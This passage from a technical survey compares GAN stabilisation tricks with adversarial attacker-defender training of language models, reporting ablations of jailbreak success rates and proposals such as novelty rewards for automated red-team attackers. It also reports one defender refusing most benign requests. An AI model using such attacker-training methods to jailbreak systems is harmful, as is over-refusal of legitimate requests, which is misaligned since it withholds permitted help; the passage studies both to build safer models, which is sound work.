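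GAN engineers balance the generator and discriminator by changing how many steps each takes. AdvGRPO alternates between ten attacker steps and ten defender steps. Longer blocks don't move the players toward equilibrium in the game $xy$, just as extra discriminator steps don't in the Dirac-GAN.

To test the effect of block length, Bullwinkel and colleagues alternated between the two models after every step. In another test, they started from an untrained attacker instead of one already trained alone. They trained each version three times for 300 joint steps. The table gives the average attack success rate and the standard deviation across runs.

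| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 | 22.9 ± 5.8 | 1.9 ± 0.6 |
| Switching after every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 | 28.2 ± 5.9 | 1.9 ± 0.5 |
| No attacker pretraining | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 | 29.4 ± 6.0 | 3.1 ± 2.2 |

Block length made no statistically significant difference. The largest gap, 5.3 points on Do Anything Now, is about 1.1 times its standard error. With three runs per version, a gap must be about 2.8 times its standard error to be significant at the 5 percent level.

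The evidence for pretraining the attacker is somewhat stronger. Without pretraining, the average success rate was higher on all four tests, and the gap on HarmBench was about twice its standard error. That gap is still below the threshold, and the four tests are not independent because they use the same three defenders. The runs without pretraining also varied much more on WildJailbreak, but three runs are too few to establish a difference in variability.

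Both versions had the same number of joint steps, so the attacker that skipped pretraining also had less training overall. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the head start itself matters or only the attacker's total training. Bullwinkel and colleagues got safer defenders from a larger attacker, which fits either explanation.

LifelongSA, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, separates the players further. According to Paulus and colleagues, it freezes one model while fine-tuning the other, and retrains the defender from scratch in each of two rounds. Its published Llama defender gave harmful answers to 1.3 percent of the HarmBench attacks, compared with 7.4 percent for AdvGame's defender. But it answered only 11.2 percent of WildJailbreak's benign requests, compared with 69.9 percent for AdvGame's. Alternation did not keep this defender from refusing too much, although the two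 methods also differ in other ways.

### Optimistic updates in preference games

Language models can also play games over preferences, without an attacker. Two copies of a model answer the same prompt, and the payoff is the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. If a single hidden reward determines the preferences, one answer is best and the preferences contain no cycle. Preferences can also be circular, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The model may then keep switching to whichever answer beats its current one.

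*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) applies an optimistic update to this game. In each round, the model writes pairs of answers and a judge picks the winners. The method uses these results to update a helper model. It then reuses them, without generating new answers, to take a further step from the helper, assuming that the next round's win rates will match this round's.

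They measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which adds up what two opponents could gain by playing their best replies against the model. After $T$ rounds, the bounds on this gap are

$$\frac{4\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{T}} \;\text{ for ordinary updates}, \qquad \frac{4\sqrt{D}}{T} \;\text{ for optimistic updates}$$

where $D$ is the largest KL divergence that any model can have from the starting model. For answers of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, $D$ is at least about 1,150. The gap can never exceed 1, so the optimistic bound says nothing until about round 136, and the ordinary one until about round 18,400. The bounds therefore explain little about short training runs.

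Both bounds also concern the mixture of all the models from the run, while the method returns the last one. Zhang and colleagues note that the last model may not converge, because their game has no KL penalty towards a reference model. An earlier method with that penalty does guarantee that the last model converges, but Zhang and colleagues' proof of the faster rate fails when they add the penalty. On AlpacaEval 2, the optimistic method scored 21.2 percent higher, in relative terms, than the strongest competing method with one starting model and 9.9 percent higher with another.

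Other recent work uses similar updates. *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games* (2025) applies optimistic gradient descent to alignment over several steps. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) uses the original form, which steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, in a four-player game, and its guarantee again covers the average over the run. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) samples a set of answers to one prompt, compares them in pairs and uses a two-step update to find a mixture close to equilibrium, without changing the model's weights.

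The closest experiment in attacker-defender training is in AdvGame. The defender answers each of the attacker's prompts twice, and the judge compares the prompts using only the better answer to each. If each answer is safe 70 percent of the time, the better of two independent answers is safe 91 percent of the time. Paulus and colleagues say optimistic methods inspired this choice, because the attacker then trains against a slightly improved defender. They report a slightly better defender than without the change.

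This is only loosely an optimistic update, and it has no effect on rotation in the example with two framings. If the defender guards against role-play with probability $\tfrac12 + b$ in each answer, a role-play attack now succeeds only when both answers guard against research, which has probability $(\tfrac12 - b)^2$. A research attack succeeds with probability $(\tfrac12 + b)^2$. The difference is $-2b$, the same as with a single answer, so the attacker's incentive to switch framings is unchanged.

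A true optimistic update would need little extra memory in a system like AdvGRPO, which trains small adapters and would have to store only one more set of their gradients. But it would be poorly suited to training the players in alternating blocks of ten steps. In the game $xy$, a player's gradient stays constant while its opponent is frozen, so the correction would be zero in nine of every ten steps. Policy gradients are also very noisy, and noise removes much of the benefit of looking ahead.

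### Opponent pools and novelty rewards

GAN researchers replay old generated samples so that the discriminator doesn't forget them. An attacker-defender system can save old attacks, or whole past attackers, and keep training the defender on them. The mix of old and new prompts affects the defender's training because real defenders share weights across prompts. Old prompts would not distort the training of a defender that learned its response to each prompt independently.

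In the example with two framings, suppose half of the defender's training prompts come from a pool that covers several full cycles, so it contains both framings equally often. The defender then reacts half as strongly when the attacker changes its preferred framing. The eigenvalues fall from $\pm 2i$ to about $\pm 1.4i$, so the players still circle, but more slowly. A pool that covers only part of a cycle is mostly a delayed copy of the attacker and has the same drawback as a moving average. Combining a long pool with a KL penalty should work better than either alone, because the penalty supplies the inward pull.

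There is little evidence that training against a pool of opponents helps. The red-team game by Ma, Yang and colleagues trains populations of players, and DuoGuard retrains its classifier on all the data collected so far, but neither result isolates the effect of keeping old opponents. ScratchGAN gained nothing from training against past versions of its generator and discriminator. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training the attacker against a varied pool of defenders and adding outside jailbreaks in many styles to the defender's training data, but they tested neither idea.

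A pool helps the defender remember, but it does not make the attacker's current output more varied. In GANs, discriminators that look at several samples at once do this, because they can detect repetition. The counterpart is a novelty reward, which pays an attack more if it differs from the others in its group or from earlier ones. Take the earlier example of ten framings, one of which succeeds 80 percent of the time and the other nine 60 percent. Let $p_i$ be the share of attacks that use framing $i$ and $s_i$ its success rate, and pay the attacker

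$$s_i + \nu(1 - p_i)$$

where $1 - p_i$ is the chance that another attack uses a different framing. The attacker settles where all the framings earn the same reward. With $\nu = 0.5$ the best framing gets 46 percent of the attacks and the others 6 percent each, and the average success rate is 69 percent. Without the novelty reward or a KL penalty, the attacker would use only the best framing and succeed 80 percent of the time.

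Earlier work reports that novelty rewards help attackers that train against a fixed model. La Malfa and colleagues describe a method by Hong and colleagues that rewards attacks for being both successful and new. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe one by Beutel and colleagues that measures diversity in embedding space and produced effective, varied attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues propose adding such a reward to AdvGRPO because their attempts to preserve the randomness of individual words barely changed the attacker's framings. They also suggest giving the attacker several strategy instructions during training. They report no results for either proposal yet.

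A novelty reward requires engineers to choose what counts as different and how much variety is enough, whereas a GAN gets both from its data. The discriminator of Damani and colleagues comes closer to a GAN, because it learns to recognise features that appear more often in the model's output than in human examples. It scores one output at a time, so it detects repetition across outputs only by continuing to train. To measure the variety of the model's stories, they had GPT-5.5 label 200 of them for 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing, and checked how widely the labels were spread. A collection of human-written jailbreaks could serve as the examples for an attacker, but none of their experiments trained an attacker.

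### The remedies side by side

| GAN remedy | Counterpart in attacker-defender training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Damping from R1 | KL penalty towards a reference model | Damps rotation in small games but moves the solution; neither AdvGame's nor AdvGRPO's ablations vary it |
| Penalty on the discriminator's slope | None for words; attacks on embeddings or hidden activations are the continuous alternative | Latent adversarial training was about as safe as AdvGame on two tests and much safer on Do Anything Now, but the model was far less useful |
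| Averaging the generator's weights | Averaged models write the training data | Attack success on HarmBench fell from 19.9% to 4.7% with DPO but rose from 14.9% to 33.6% with GRPO |
| Number of steps per player | Length of the alternating blocks | No difference beyond the spread of three runs |
| Pretraining the weaker player | Training the attacker alone first | Better averages on all four tests, but within the spread |
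| Optimistic update | Optimistic mirror descent | Better scores in preference games; AdvGame's looser version gave a slightly better defender |
| Replay of old samples | Pools of past attacks or opponents | Used in population training and DuoGuard, but not isolated; proposed for AdvGRPO |
| Discriminator that sees several samples | Novelty reward | Reported to help against fixed models; proposed for AdvGRPO |
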